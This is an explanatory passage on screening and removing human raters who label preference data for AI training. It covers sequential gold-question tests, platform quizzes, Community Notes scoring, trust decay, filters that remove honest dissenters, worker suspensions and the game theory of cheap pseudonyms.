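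Suppose a platform wants to admit raters who are right 90% of the time and remove those who are right 60% of the time, with a 5% risk of error each way. A newcomer's total starts at zero and changes with each gold question:

right answer: ln(0.90/0.60) = +0.405

wrong answer: ln(0.10/0.40) = −1.386

The platform admits the rater if the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and removes them if it falls to −2.94. A wrong answer counts more than three times as much as a right one because a rater who is 60% accurate makes four times as many mistakes as one who is 90% accurate, but still gives two-thirds as many right answers.

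Eight right answers in a row bring the total to 3.24, which is enough for admission. Three wrong answers in a row bring it to −4.16, which is low enough for removal. A new rater who makes one early mistake needs eleven right answers instead of eight.

On average, a 60% rater's total falls by 0.311 per gold question. The test removes such raters 95% of the time and admits them 5% of the time, so if it always stopped exactly on a limit, their average final total would be about −2.65. Reaching that total takes about 2.65 / 0.311 = 8.5 gold questions. If one task in ten is a gold question, the rater completes about 85 tasks before the test ends. About 76 of those are ordinary pairs, and the rater gets about 30 of them wrong.

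The same formula gives 11.7 gold questions for a 90% rater. Both figures are slightly low because the last answer usually takes the total past the limit. An exact count gives about 11 and 13. A fixed-length test would need about 20 gold questions for similar error rates.

A bad rater does more damage when a smaller share of tasks are gold questions. Toloka's *How to check Tolokers* advises customers of that marketplace to make at least 1% of tasks gold questions. At exactly 1%, the 60% rater would complete about 850 tasks before removal instead of 85. A platform can also put all the gold questions first, so that a bad rater labels nothing of value before removal, but it then pays for answers it already has or asks newcomers to work for free.

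The sequential test can account for initial trust by giving newcomers a head start. If four newcomers in five are 90% raters and the rest are 60% raters, the odds are 4 to 1 in a newcomer's favor, and the total can start at ln(4), or 1.386. The platform then admits a newcomer after four right answers in a row and removes one after four wrong answers in a row. By Wald's formulas, the share of good raters wrongly removed falls from 5% to about 1%, but the share of bad raters admitted rises from 5% to about 20%. Bad raters would still make up only 5% of those admitted, because few newcomers are bad. If the real share of bad newcomers is higher than the platform believes, the head start lets in many more bad raters.

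The test also works poorly for raters whose accuracy falls between the two levels. A rater who is right 75% of the time has a little under a 50% chance of being admitted. A platform that wants a firm decision about such raters has to move the two levels closer together, which makes the test longer.

### Quizzes and minimum scores

Appen, whose labelling platform was formerly called CrowdFlower and then Figure Eight, tests raters first in a quiz and then during the work. The quiz contains only test questions, Appen's name for gold questions. Appen's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe a quiz of five questions on a job that shows five items per page. People who fail it receive no pay and can never work on that job. A quiz this short is only a rough filter. If the customer sets a pass mark of four out of five, about a third of raters who are right 60% of the time will pass, and about 8% of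 those who are right 90% of the time will fail.

Raters who pass still get test questions during ordinary work. If their accuracy falls below the minimum, Appen removes them from the job. The customer chooses the minimum and how often test questions appear.

Toloka's documentation gives an example of a similar rule. The platform first scores a rater after seven gold questions, then uses the ten most recent answers, and denies access if fewer than 75% are right. A rater who gets five of the first seven right therefore loses access. About 84% of raters who are right 60% of the time would fail this first check, but so would 15% of raters who are right 90% of the time. With ten answers, a 90% rater has about a 7% chance of being below the threshold at any given moment, and repeated checks make it more likely that the rater will fail at some point. The customer can choose a ban of minutes, hours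 or days, or a permanent one, and the short bans make more sense when the score is based on so few answers.

Developers who hire a smaller group of raters can give each candidate a longer test. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs and wrote answers to sensitive prompts. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement with its own researchers on the flags and rankings, and a score of 6 out of 7 for the writing. It also hired a second group without this screening to evaluate the finished models. Raters in the second group agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% in the screened group. This comparison does not suggest that screening made raters more consistent, though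 agreement is only one sign of quality and the screening also tested sensitivity to the needs of different groups.

A year later, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Llama 2* that Meta screened raters with four tests in a row. In one, candidates graded and ranked answers in 31 questions and passed if they agreed with Meta's team on more than 26. For the 2025 NVIDIA dataset, Wang and colleagues relied partly on raters' existing qualifications, such as degrees and work experience. A degree is harder to get than a passing quiz score, but it doesn't show whether a rater will read the answers carefully.

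### Earning influence on Community Notes

Some platforms admit people fairly easily and then give them influence in stages. Community Notes, on the social network X, is one of the best-documented examples because X publishes its scoring rules and data. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful. The volunteers judge single notes rather than preference pairs, but X still has to decide how much to trust each rater.

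*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person needs at least six months on X, a verified phone number and a clean record to join Community Notes. Newcomers can rate notes but not write them. In 2022, Twitter (now X) announced that each newcomer would start with a Rating Impact of zero and could write notes after reaching five. Rating Impact goes up when a person's rating matches the status a note later receives and goes down when the two are opposite.

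A separate score determines whether a person's ratings have their full effect. An older version of the program's guide, Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, gives this formula:

rater score = (s − 10h) / t

Here t is the number of ratings that count towards the score, s is how many of them matched the note's final status, and h is the number of clearly abusive notes the person rated as helpful. A rating counts only if the person made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note's status was known. Otherwise, raters could raise their scores by copying known results.

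The system calculates note scores twice. The second round includes only people who have made at least 10 ratings and have a rater score of at least 0.66, with further conditions for those who have also written notes. A rater who has matched the final status on 30 of 40 notes has a score of 0.75, so the second round includes their ratings. If they also rated one abusive note as helpful, their score drops to 0.50 and the second round excludes their ratings. They can still rate notes, and 19 more matches in a row would bring their score back above 0.66.

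Writers similarly lose the ability to submit notes if at least three of their last five ended up as Not Helpful (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Auditing the Auditors*).

BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* quotes Twitter's announcement that making newcomers earn the right to write notes had raised average note quality "so much" that the company would apply the rule to existing members too. The quoted announcement gives no figures.

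Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after October 1, 2022, shortly after Rating Impact began. The share of raters whose ratings placed them in the minority camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those still in it moved closer to the center. The researchers conclude that people had started to rate strategically, guessing which way the majority would go. A before-and-after comparison can't prove this, especially as Twitter changed owners that month. But existing members shifted more than people who joined later, which fits this explanation.

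X has since built a more explicit form of probation for AI systems that write notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe a trial in which automated checks assess each system's 50 most recent notes. At least 95% need working links and at least 98% have to pass a filter for abuse. A further model checks whether the notes address the post's claims without giving opinions. After that, the number of notes the system can submit depends on its hit rate over the past 14 days:

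hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes

A writer with a hit rate of 10% can write 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20% can write the maximum of 500. The hit rate excludes notes with few ratings and no final status, so writers don't lose standing for choosing obscure posts.

Of the 65 accounts that began the trial, 32 passed and published, 15 passed but published nothing, 13 never submitted 50 notes, and only 5 failed the quality checks. With so few failures, the daily quota provides most of the control over accounts. Raters could have a similar quota, starting at a few pairs a day and rising as they answer more gold questions.

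### Forgetting old evidence

A good track record can also keep a rater's score high after their accuracy drops. Suppose a rater who started at Beta(1,1) has answered 90 gold questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, for a score of 0.89, and then starts getting every question wrong. If every answer counts equally, their score falls below 0.75 after 20 more wrong answers, which takes about 200 tasks if one task in ten is a gold question.

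Trust decay shortens this delay by giving older evidence less weight. If the platform multiplies all earlier evidence by 0.9 each time a new gold answer arrives, a long record counts for only about as much as ten recent answers. A rater who gets 90% of gold questions right typically has a score of about 0.83, and two wrong answers in a row lower it to 0.69.

Discounting old answers faster causes more false alarms. A rater whose accuracy stays at 90% will, by chance, get two gold questions in a row wrong about once every 110. Toloka's rule of using the last ten answers has the same problem and is cruder, because an answer counts fully until it is ten questions old and then not at all.

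Evidence can also lose weight with time rather than with new answers. Cairn halves the weight of its evidence every three days, a rate Chard and colleagues chose for online tools and services that can break without notice. That rate would penalize raters for taking a holiday. By Cairn's formulas, two weeks away would lower the score of a rater with 90 right and 10 wrong answers from 0.88 to 0.65, and raise that of a rater with 10 right and 90 wrong from 0.12 to 0.35. A half-life of months would suit people better, and the platform could also let good records fade faster than bad ones.

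### Raters who behave well until trusted

A dishonest rater can get past the entry test by working carefully until they have full standing. In the sequential test, this can take as few as eight gold questions, or about 80 tasks, and the platform pays for the work. Testing therefore has to continue after admission.

Chard and colleagues simulated agents that gave correct answers for a while and then only wrong ones. Cairn's scores identified 95% of them during the simulation and the rest in longer runs. But once their scores fell, these agents received little work, so the evidence against them faded. They then received work again and misbehaved until the scores identified them again.

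Cutting off agents' work completely made bad agents harder to detect. The researchers compared several ways of assigning tasks to a pool of agents, some of which always gave wrong answers. They measured detection on a scale where 1 means finding every bad agent with no false alarms. Detection was 1.00 when the system assigned tasks at random and 0.94 when agents with higher scores were more likely to get them. It fell to 0.07 when a strict filter excluded agents with low scores or too little evidence, because excluded agents produced no new results to judge. The filter may still have prevented harm, since an agent without work can't give wrong answers, but it couldn't separate bad agents from unlucky or new ones.

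This is a reason for a rating platform to put raters it doubts on probation before removing them. The platform can keep sending them gold questions, along with ordinary pairs whose labels it sets aside until their scores recover. It spends some money on the extra labels but learns whether the bad run was due to chance.

A platform can also limit what a newly trusted rater can gain. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* say that the marketplace capped the number of tasks a worker could do in a day, partly to stop automated work, and held a new worker's earnings until at least ten days after their first submission. Holding earnings gives the platform time to complete checks before it pays, but has no effect on volunteers or on people who want to influence a result rather than earn money.

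None of these measures catches a rater who is dishonest only about pairs that include one company's model, unless some gold questions include that model.

### What happens to a removed rater's labels

After removing a rater, the platform still has the labels they produced. Appen takes the strictest approach. Its *Quality Management* says it excludes all of the removed person's judgements on the job from the final results and replaces them with work from someone above the minimum accuracy. Toloka leaves more to the customer, and its documentation lists one rule for discarding banned raters' answers and another for sending rejected tasks to other people.

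Discarding all of a removed rater's labels is simple, but it can waste useful work. The 60% rater who lasted 85 tasks got about 46 of 76 ordinary pairs right. If the platform weights votes by accuracy, as Dawid and Skene's method does, it can keep those labels at a low weight. If it has only one label per pair and treats all labels equally, it should replace them.

The choice is harder when a rater was good for 1,000 tasks and then changed, because deleting all of their labels loses the good ones and keeping them all leaves the bad ones in. Ideally, the platform would delete only the labels from after the change, but gold questions show only roughly when that happened. With one gold question in ten, even a rater who suddenly gets everything wrong could produce nine bad labels before the first wrong gold answer. A rater who becomes careless will still get some gold questions right, which makes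 the date even less certain. Deleting an extra 50 or 100 labels from before the first sign of trouble is a reasonable precaution if the platform can afford to replace them.

Deleting a removed rater's labels doesn't undo all their effects. If the platform scores raters by comparing them with one another, those labels also affected other raters' scores, so it has to recalculate them. A leaderboard operator can refit the ranking formula without the deleted votes. A developer who has already trained a reward model on the labels has to retrain it, and then perhaps the chatbot that learned from it.

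### Coming back

Removal can be temporary. Top workers on Mechanical Turk could hold Masters status, which gave them access to reserved tasks. Amazon could revoke it if their performance declined, but they could earn it again. Community Notes lets raters regain influence through later ratings. Under both systems, raters can recover if they improve or if the platform misjudged them.

A returning rater shouldn't start with the same trust as a new one, because the platform already has evidence about them. Suppose the platform removed someone after 10 right and 20 wrong answers to gold questions, and lets them return three months later. With a Beta(8,2) start, discarding the old record would put them back at 0.80. Keeping half of it would add 5 right and 10 wrong answers to the starting counts, for a score of 13/25 = 0.52. They would then need 35 right gold answers in a row to return to 0.80,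 which would take about 350 tasks if one in ten is a gold question. If they could open a new account that starts at 0.80, they would have no good reason to repair the old one.

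## Do these checks remove honest raters who disagree?

When a question has no correct answer, a rater who disagrees with the others may be careless or may just have a different opinion. Suppose every pair on a platform divides readers 73 to 27, like the goldfish poems. A rater who always prefers the more popular answer agrees with a randomly chosen rater 73% of the time. A coin-flipper agrees 50% of the time, and a careful reader with consistently unusual taste only 27%. A platform that removes the raters with the lowest agreement will remove that reader before the coin-flipper. Some of the scoring models described earlier would count the reader's votes in reverse.

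Removing people for low agreement also makes a filter look successful whether or not it worked. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) used Mechanical Turk workers to label Reddit submissions by their stance on Brexit. In the first two large batches, agreement between workers was 0.746 and 0.710, below the expected 0.80. The researchers checked the labels and found several prolific workers who had not read the texts. After they removed everyone below a cut-off on an agreement score and had the submissions relabelled, agreement rose to 0.866 and 0.908. Some of the removed workers were clearly cheating. But agreement tends to rise when dissenters are removed, whatever their reasons for disagreeing, so the increase doesn't show that the cut-off spared honest workers.

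### What spam filters remove

Testing a filter properly requires data in which someone has already identified the spammers by other means. *Balancing Quality and Variation* considered 22 datasets and could use only two. One was DICES-350, in which 123 people rated 350 items from chatbot conversations for harm on a three-point scale. Its creators had marked 19 of the raters as spammers. The other was a survey in which 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 questions about their work on a seven-point scale. Its researchers had marked 40 of them as spammers. These labels were based on manual checks, attention checks and records of how people worked, though some may be wrong.

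The study scored every rater with three filters and removed the lowest scorers first. The first filter averaged each rater's Cohen's kappa with every other rater. Kappa measures how much two raters agree after allowing for chance. The second, CrowdTruth, also rewards agreement but penalizes disagreement less on ambiguous questions. The third, MACE, estimates how often each rater gives the true answer instead of spamming, and which answers they favor when they spam.

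Removing nobody already classifies 85% of the DICES raters correctly, because 104 of the 123 were honest. A filter improves on that only if more than half the people it removes are spammers. Kappa and MACE managed this on DICES and did best when they removed 2–4% of raters, or about three to five people, which left at least 14 of the 19 spammers in the data. On the survey, no filter ever beat removing nobody.

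This measure treats losing an honest rater and keeping a spammer as equally bad, which a developer might dispute. The study therefore also measured how far the average label on each question was from the average among honest raters alone. On the survey, this error barely changed while the filters removed fewer than 5% of raters, then grew. On DICES it also grew eventually, fastest with CrowdTruth. The filters also generally reduced the variety of answers. Removing raters at random did not, so the loss came from which raters the filters removed rather than simply from having fewer raters.

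The study concludes that removing fewer than 5% of raters works best. That figure is more useful as a warning about these filters than as a setting to copy, because it comes from two datasets, neither made up of preference pairs, in which 15–19% of raters were spammers. A marketplace where half the accounts are spam would have to remove far more, and would need better evidence than agreement to decide which accounts to remove.

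The researchers then simulated spammers to see what the filters were missing. All three filters did better than removing nobody when the spammers answered at random, but kappa and CrowdTruth never did when the spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer. MACE found all of these spammers on DICES but failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer, so someone who always gave it looked perfectly competent.

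A filter that removes the raters who agree least with others can remove strict honest raters first and spammers last. Suppose 73% of honest raters call each conversation safe. A spammer who clicks "safe" every time without reading matches a random honest rater 73% of the time. An honest rater who calls 73% of conversations safe matches 61% of the time, and a stricter one who calls only 40% safe matches 45% of the time.

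Real spammers were more like the simulated spammers who repeated a single answer than those who answered at random. Most gave labels that looked like anyone else's, and the few who stood out gave unusually uniform answers. The study suggests adding other evidence, such as time spent on each task and answers to gold questions.

### Disagreeing with others and contradicting oneself

Repeated questions test whether raters agree with themselves instead. The table compares the two kinds of check.

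| Rater | Agrees with others | Repeats their own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, with common opinions | Usually | Usually |
| Careful, with unusual opinions | Rarely | Usually |
| Answers at random | By chance | By chance |
| Always gives the most common answer | Often | Always |

Neither check catches someone who always gives the most common answer. A platform also can't expose them by swapping the left and right answers, because a harm rating has no such pair.

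Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found 44 cases of raters contradicting themselves in PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100. In each case, someone had scored identical answers to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater had no real opinion to report.

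Their main result on filtering uses a looser test. In another dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harm, and nobody scored the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy, and calculated for each rater:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / variance expected in a random set of their scores

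A ratio well below 1 means that the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The paper's abstract says that filtering shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, half the gap between the two groups.

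The researchers also simulated panels of five raters that decided by majority vote whether a prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flipped the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. In their detailed count, the verdict flipped for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half of raters and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half.

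This test can't separate carelessness from attention to detail, so it doesn't show that careful people see more harm and that the others are adding noise. Suppose two raters' scores both have a variance of 900 across the whole dataset. On five prompts about privacy, one gives scores of 85, 90, 90, 95 and 100, for an inconsistency of about 0.04. The other gives 10, 20, 60, 90 and 95, for an inconsistency of about 1.7. The second rater may be clicking carelessly, or may see a difference between finding an official's office address and tracking a former partner.

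The result does show that filtering on this measure would make the labels stricter. A platform might not notice the change by checking the remaining raters' backgrounds, because age, politics, education and the other traits that Ghafouri and colleagues tested explained almost none of the inconsistency. The remaining raters could have the same mix of backgrounds as the original group and still hold different opinions on average. The researchers acknowledge that it is still an open question whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

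A rater's answers to exact repeats are better grounds for removal, and repeats are cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 job.

### When a platform may discard an outlier

Even if a platform could identify every careless rater, it would still have to decide what to do with careful raters who disagree. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that this decision depends on what the ratings are for. Coyne distinguishes three possible roles for raters (extension, evidence and authority) and divides evidence into evidence about facts and about opinions.

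| Model | What raters do | Can disagreement justify removal? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for | Yes, if raters often disagree with the designers |
| Evidence about facts | Help to find a correct answer | Sometimes, but expertise also matters |
| Evidence about opinions | Show what a population thinks | No |
| Authority | Decide on behalf of the public, as a representative group | No |

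Suppose 27 of 100 raters find a joke offensive. If the company wants raters to apply a policy that allows such jokes, those 27 are making a mistake. If it wants to estimate how many people the joke would offend, it needs to count all 27. Removing the ten raters who agree least with the others, all from that group, would leave 17 out of 90 and lower the estimate from 27% to 19%. If the raters are there to decide the matter for the public, removing those ten takes away their votes.

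When OpenAI screened workers for InstructGPT, it looked for about 75% agreement with its own researchers, which fits the extension model. The company said it was aligning the system to those researchers' preferences. Coyne places a 2022 Anthropic project, by contrast, under evidence. Anthropic let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them by agreement, though it banned a few whose work was very poor.

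Both choices are defensible, but combining them can be misleading. A company might remove raters who disagree with its staff and still say that its chatbot reflects the public's values. Coyne warns that this makes the company look less responsible for the chatbot's behavior than it is.

Even on questions of fact, the majority may know less than the minority. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, discusses a study of Twitter posts from vulnerable groups in Chicago. Students consistently underestimated how aggressive the posts were, while community members flagged more of them. On a platform where most raters were students, an agreement filter could remove the people who best understood the posts.

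Coyne recommends separating the qualities that raters judge and choosing a model for each one. A platform could then keep a separate trust score for each kind of question, so that the ratings of someone who often misapplies the company's style guide would still count on what is offensive. This is no reason to keep raters who don't read the answers, because their clicks express no opinion. But where the aim is to learn or represent what people think, the platform needs evidence other than disagreement to identify them.

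### What removal means for workers

Paid raters who lose an account lose income, often without learning why. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which represents workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, studied this with the advocacy group TechEquity. Their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the US and interviews with 15 of them between April and July 2025. About 31% of respondents reported a suspension, and 88% of those said they were not paid during it. At the survey's median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, each week without work costs a worker $435. Only 14% said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, while 50% called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear.

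The organizers found respondents through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints, so these percentages may not hold for the whole workforce. The sample also includes content moderators and writers, and the 31% covers suspensions of every kind.

In the interviews, one former worker on the labelling platform Outlier said that the company treated subjective projects as if they were objective. This worker was an expert in business, but a reviewer who wasn't had marked their work down. Managers often advised workers to raise their average by doing more tasks instead of appealing. Another former Outlier worker lost access for three months and received what looked like an automated reply from support. A manager they had worked with eventually got the account reopened.

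A long record of good work gives raters limited protection against removal. Computer Weekly's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers suspended without explanation* (2024) reports that hundreds of people lost access to the marketplace that year, probably because of a fault in Amazon's payment system. Turkopticon, a workers' group, collected 305 reports of suspensions and confirmed 146 reinstatements. Amazon disputed the reinstatement figure and said that the problem had affected a relatively small group and that every case had been resolved. The suspensions show how removal without explanation can drive away good raters, although they did not result from quality checks. Krista Pawloski, who was affected by an earlier wave of suspensions, had about 140 rejections in almost a million tasks and now did hardly any work on the site.

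In *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025), a study of platform workers in South Asia, one worker reports a similar problem. After moving to Japan, they found that their old account no longer worked. They opened a new one, and the platform suspended it immediately.

The threat of penalties also affects raters who keep their accounts. According to Munir and colleagues, workers often report that customers discourage subjective answers and refuse to pay for work that departs from instructions. Workers therefore give the answer they think the customer wants. Agreement then rises even if the platform removes nobody, and no filter can recover the opinions workers withheld. Community Notes raters may have reacted the same way when their influence began to depend on matching the final result.

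### Why platforms keep their checks secret

Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, doesn't tell them exactly why it has put their account on hold. Prolific's *Why is my participant account on hold?* explains that revealing the specific checks could help people get around them. An appeal can take four weeks or longer, and Prolific accepts no further appeal if it upholds the decision. People can still withdraw money they have earned.

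Amazon Mechanical Turk gave its side around the start of 2020 in *Important updates on MTurk marketplace integrity, Worker identity and Requester tools*. It said that investigators reviewed 99% of suspicious activity within 18 hours of detection, and that anyone could appeal a warning or suspension and get a separate investigation. It added that some of its loudest critics were people it had suspended for fraud or other abuse. That is a fair reason to be cautious about individual complaints, but secrecy also makes Amazon's account hard for outsiders to check.

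Platforms have more reason to keep some details secret than others. If a platform tells a rater which gold question they got wrong, the rater can share the answer and the question loses its value. Telling the rater that they got five out of ten right, when the minimum was 75%, reveals much less. Prolific already gives this kind of explanation to people who finish studies too quickly, according to Prolific's *Why is my participant account temporarily restricted from accessing studies?*. They see a banner that identifies the trigger, and they get a warning the first time and a one-hour block if they do it again. However, someone who knows the trigger can leave the page open longer without reading any more carefully.

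Appeals matter because even a fairly accurate filter flags many honest people when most raters are honest. Suppose 150 of 1,000 raters are spammers, and a filter flags half of the spammers and 5% of the honest raters. It flags 75 spammers and about 43 honest raters, so more than a third of the people it flags are honest. A short retest with new gold questions could clear many of the honest raters within minutes, if the questions test careful reading and not opinion.

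## Why do cheap new accounts undermine trust scores?

Everything so far has assumed that each person has exactly one account. If raters can open more, removal costs them only the price of a new account, which they can weigh against their pay. Suppose each task pays $0.20. In the sequential test described earlier, a rater who is right 60% of the time completes about 85 tasks before removal and earns about $17. If a new account costs less than $17, the rater can profit by getting one and starting again.

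Skimming also saves the rater time. If it takes two minutes to read a pair properly and 20 seconds to skim it, honest work pays $6 an hour. Someone who skims finishes 85 tasks in about 28 minutes and, after spending $5 on the next account, has made $12, or about $25 an hour. Honest work pays better only when an account costs more than about $14.

More frequent gold questions make each account less profitable. The test takes about 8.5 gold questions to remove this rater, so if half of a newcomer's tasks are gold questions instead of a tenth, the rater is removed after about 17 tasks, having earned $3.40. But the platform can't tell a returning rater from a real newcomer, so honest newcomers get the extra testing too. If the platform tests everyone at this rate for their first 200 tasks, in case someone gets careless after passing, each honest newcomer answers 100 gold questions instead of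 20. The platform pays $16 for the extra 80, or the newcomer loses that amount if they are unpaid.

Re-entry also makes the test less accurate than it looks. The test wrongly admits 5% of these raters, but that rate is per account, not per person. Someone who tries 14 times has a better than even chance of getting an account through, and earns about $17 from each failed attempt.

### Why penalties stop at a fresh start

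A trust score can't punish anyone below the standing of a fresh account, because at that point they can simply open one. If new accounts cost something, the penalty can go a little further:

worst outcome for the rater = value of a fresh account − account cost

On a platform where newcomers start at 0.80, a rater whose score has dropped to 0.52 or 0.10 does better by opening a new account. If that takes five minutes, a permanent ban is no worse than a short suspension. Methods that count a hostile rater's labels in reverse have the same weakness, because the reversal ends when the rater switches accounts.

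The platform can lower the starting score so that fewer raters gain by replacing their account with a new one. If new accounts start at 0.20, a rater at 0.52 would keep their account and try to raise its score. But a new rater who is right 90% of the time would then need about 600 tasks to earn full standing, as calculated earlier.

People who run many accounts at once cause a different problem. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) treat this and re-entry, which they call whitewashing, as separate threats to reputation systems. If every fresh account has influence w and one person opens n of them, then

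total influence = n × w

The combined influence of new accounts has no upper limit unless w, the weight of a newcomer's vote, is zero. For example, if an established rater's vote counts as 1 and a newcomer's as 0.05, then 20,000 new accounts have as much influence as 1,000 established raters. At $0.50 an account, they would cost $10,000. Halving the newcomer's weight would double the price to $20,000, but it would not limit how much influence someone could buy.

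The platform could give newcomers no influence until they pass a test, but one person can pass it under many names, so the test only adds to the work of creating each account. Capping one person's total influence requires some way to limit accounts as a group, for instance through vouching, where an existing rater risks some of their own standing to support a newcomer.

### A game in which players can change their names

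Online communities had these problems long before preference data collection did. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) describe a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in a support group. When members found her out, she moved on to other groups with new stories. After a similar hoax, a group of about 400 parents of premature babies began checking that members really were parents, and the suspicion put off some honest newcomers.

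Friedman and Resnick used game theory to work out how large this cost has to be. In their model, a large group of players meet in random pairs each round. The two players in each pair choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and the table shows what a player earns.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player defects | 2 | 0 |

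This is the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting always earns one point more in the current round, so players cooperate only if defecting loses them points later. After each round, newcomers replace a share α of the players. If α is 0.1, the average player stays for ten rounds. All players can see the full history of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free and look like a newcomer. Efficiency is the average number of points per player per round, which is 1 if everyone cooperates and 0 if everyone defects.

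If names are fixed, a simple rule sustains cooperation. Players cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round. A player who cheats gains one point now and loses two in the next round, so players lose overall by cheating unless they are likely to leave first. Efficiency is 1, apart from losses due to occasional mistakes.

If names are free, a player who cheats can take a new one, and everyone will cooperate with them again. In theory, the group could deter cheating by agreeing to stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone defects. But Friedman and Resnick also allow for mistakes, such as pressing the wrong key or losing a connection, and one mistake would end all cooperation and reduce efficiency to 0. Shorter punishments don't solve this, because in a large group someone makes a mistake in almost every round.

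### Paying your dues

Friedman and Resnick's solution is a strategy called "pay your dues". When a newcomer meets a veteran, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes defects. Two newcomers cooperate with each other, as do two veterans. A player who breaks these rules gets no further cooperation under that name, so they have to return as a newcomer and pay dues again.

The dues must be just large enough to cancel the one point that a player gains by cheating. Suppose veterans collect dues in a share q of rounds. In such a round, a cheat who has returned as a newcomer earns two points less than they would have as a veteran if they meet a veteran, and one point less if they meet another newcomer. There is also a chance α that they leave before the next round and never pay. If mistakes are very rare and the group is large, the balance is

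(1 − α) × q × [2(1 − α) + α] = 1

With α = 0.1, veterans have to collect dues in about 58% of rounds. A newcomer then averages −0.05 points in their first round, while a veteran averages 1.06. This gap of 1.11 points, multiplied by the 90% chance of staying, equals the one point gained by cheating.

Some of the value disappears when veterans collect dues. The newcomer loses two points compared with mutual cooperation and the veteran gains only one. Over the whole group, this gives

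efficiency = 1 − α/(2 − α)

When 10% of players leave each round (α = 0.1), efficiency is 0.947, compared with 0.995 at 1% turnover and 0.889 at 20%. At 10% turnover, a player loses about half a point out of ten on average over their whole stay. But newcomers lose points at the start and recover some of them later by collecting dues themselves, so the loss falls mostly on people who leave early.

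Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that no player can gain by abandoning, does substantially better. They first show that veterans must expect to earn sufficiently more than newcomers on average, or someone will gain by cheating and returning under a new name. They then show that the least wasteful way to create this gap is to have veterans take points from newcomers, because half of what a newcomer loses then goes to someone else. If newcomers instead play for low stakes until they build up a record, nobody receives what they lose.

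A group that never makes mistakes can charge dues only after a round in which somebody cheated, so newcomers usually pay nothing. In a large group with mistakes, though, there are some defections in nearly every round, and one more hardly changes the total. A player can therefore expect the same treatment as a newcomer whether they cheat or not. To deter cheating, the group has to charge newcomers in almost every round, including those who really are new.

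### How far the model fits a rating platform

The players in this model have to enforce the rules themselves. Friedman and Resnick say central rules should apply wherever possible, and their analysis then covers only the behavior those rules can't reach. A rating platform can set pay, assign tasks and close accounts. Bad labels also hurt the developer rather than another rater. The 0.947 figure therefore doesn't estimate how well a platform would work.

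The reasoning about incentives still applies:

gain from cheating before removal ≤ account cost + loss from starting again

A platform can make starting again more costly by paying newcomers less, which transfers money to established raters without destroying value. Suppose it pays newcomers $0.10 per task until they pass the sequential test and uses the savings to pay established raters more. The 60% rater then earns $8.50 per account instead of $17, so re-entry is profitable only if an account costs less than $8.50. A 90% rater needs about 117 tasks to pass and gives up about $11.70, which they recover only if they stay long enough. Mechanical Turk requesters commonly required 5,000 approved tasks, mainly to select for quality, but this also worked like a very large entry fee, at an estimated $320 in lost pay.

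In the model, players see every defection immediately, so a cheater profits for only one round. A platform learns about a rater more slowly, mostly through gold questions, and a bad rater keeps earning until they have answered enough of them. To deter cheating, the dues have to exceed the profit from that whole period.

The model also assumes that nearly everyone is motivated by the points. Someone who wants to push one company's AI model up a ranking may not care what a task pays, and would treat the dues as a business expense. The model also doesn't cover a person who uses a hundred names at once.

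On unpaid voting sites, the dues would have to take another form, such as less influence for new accounts. Honest visitors might not mind, since they come for the free models. But if most visitors vote only a few times, the site would lose a lot of information, because most of its votes would come from accounts that still had reduced influence. Friedman and Resnick's theorem covers only turnover below 30% per round.

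### Fees, bonds and a single pseudonym

A platform can charge newcomers an entry fee and trust them immediately, instead of treating them badly at first. The fee only transfers money, so in principle it wastes nothing. Friedman and Resnick are less keen on long registration forms, which also discourage re-entry but waste users' time.

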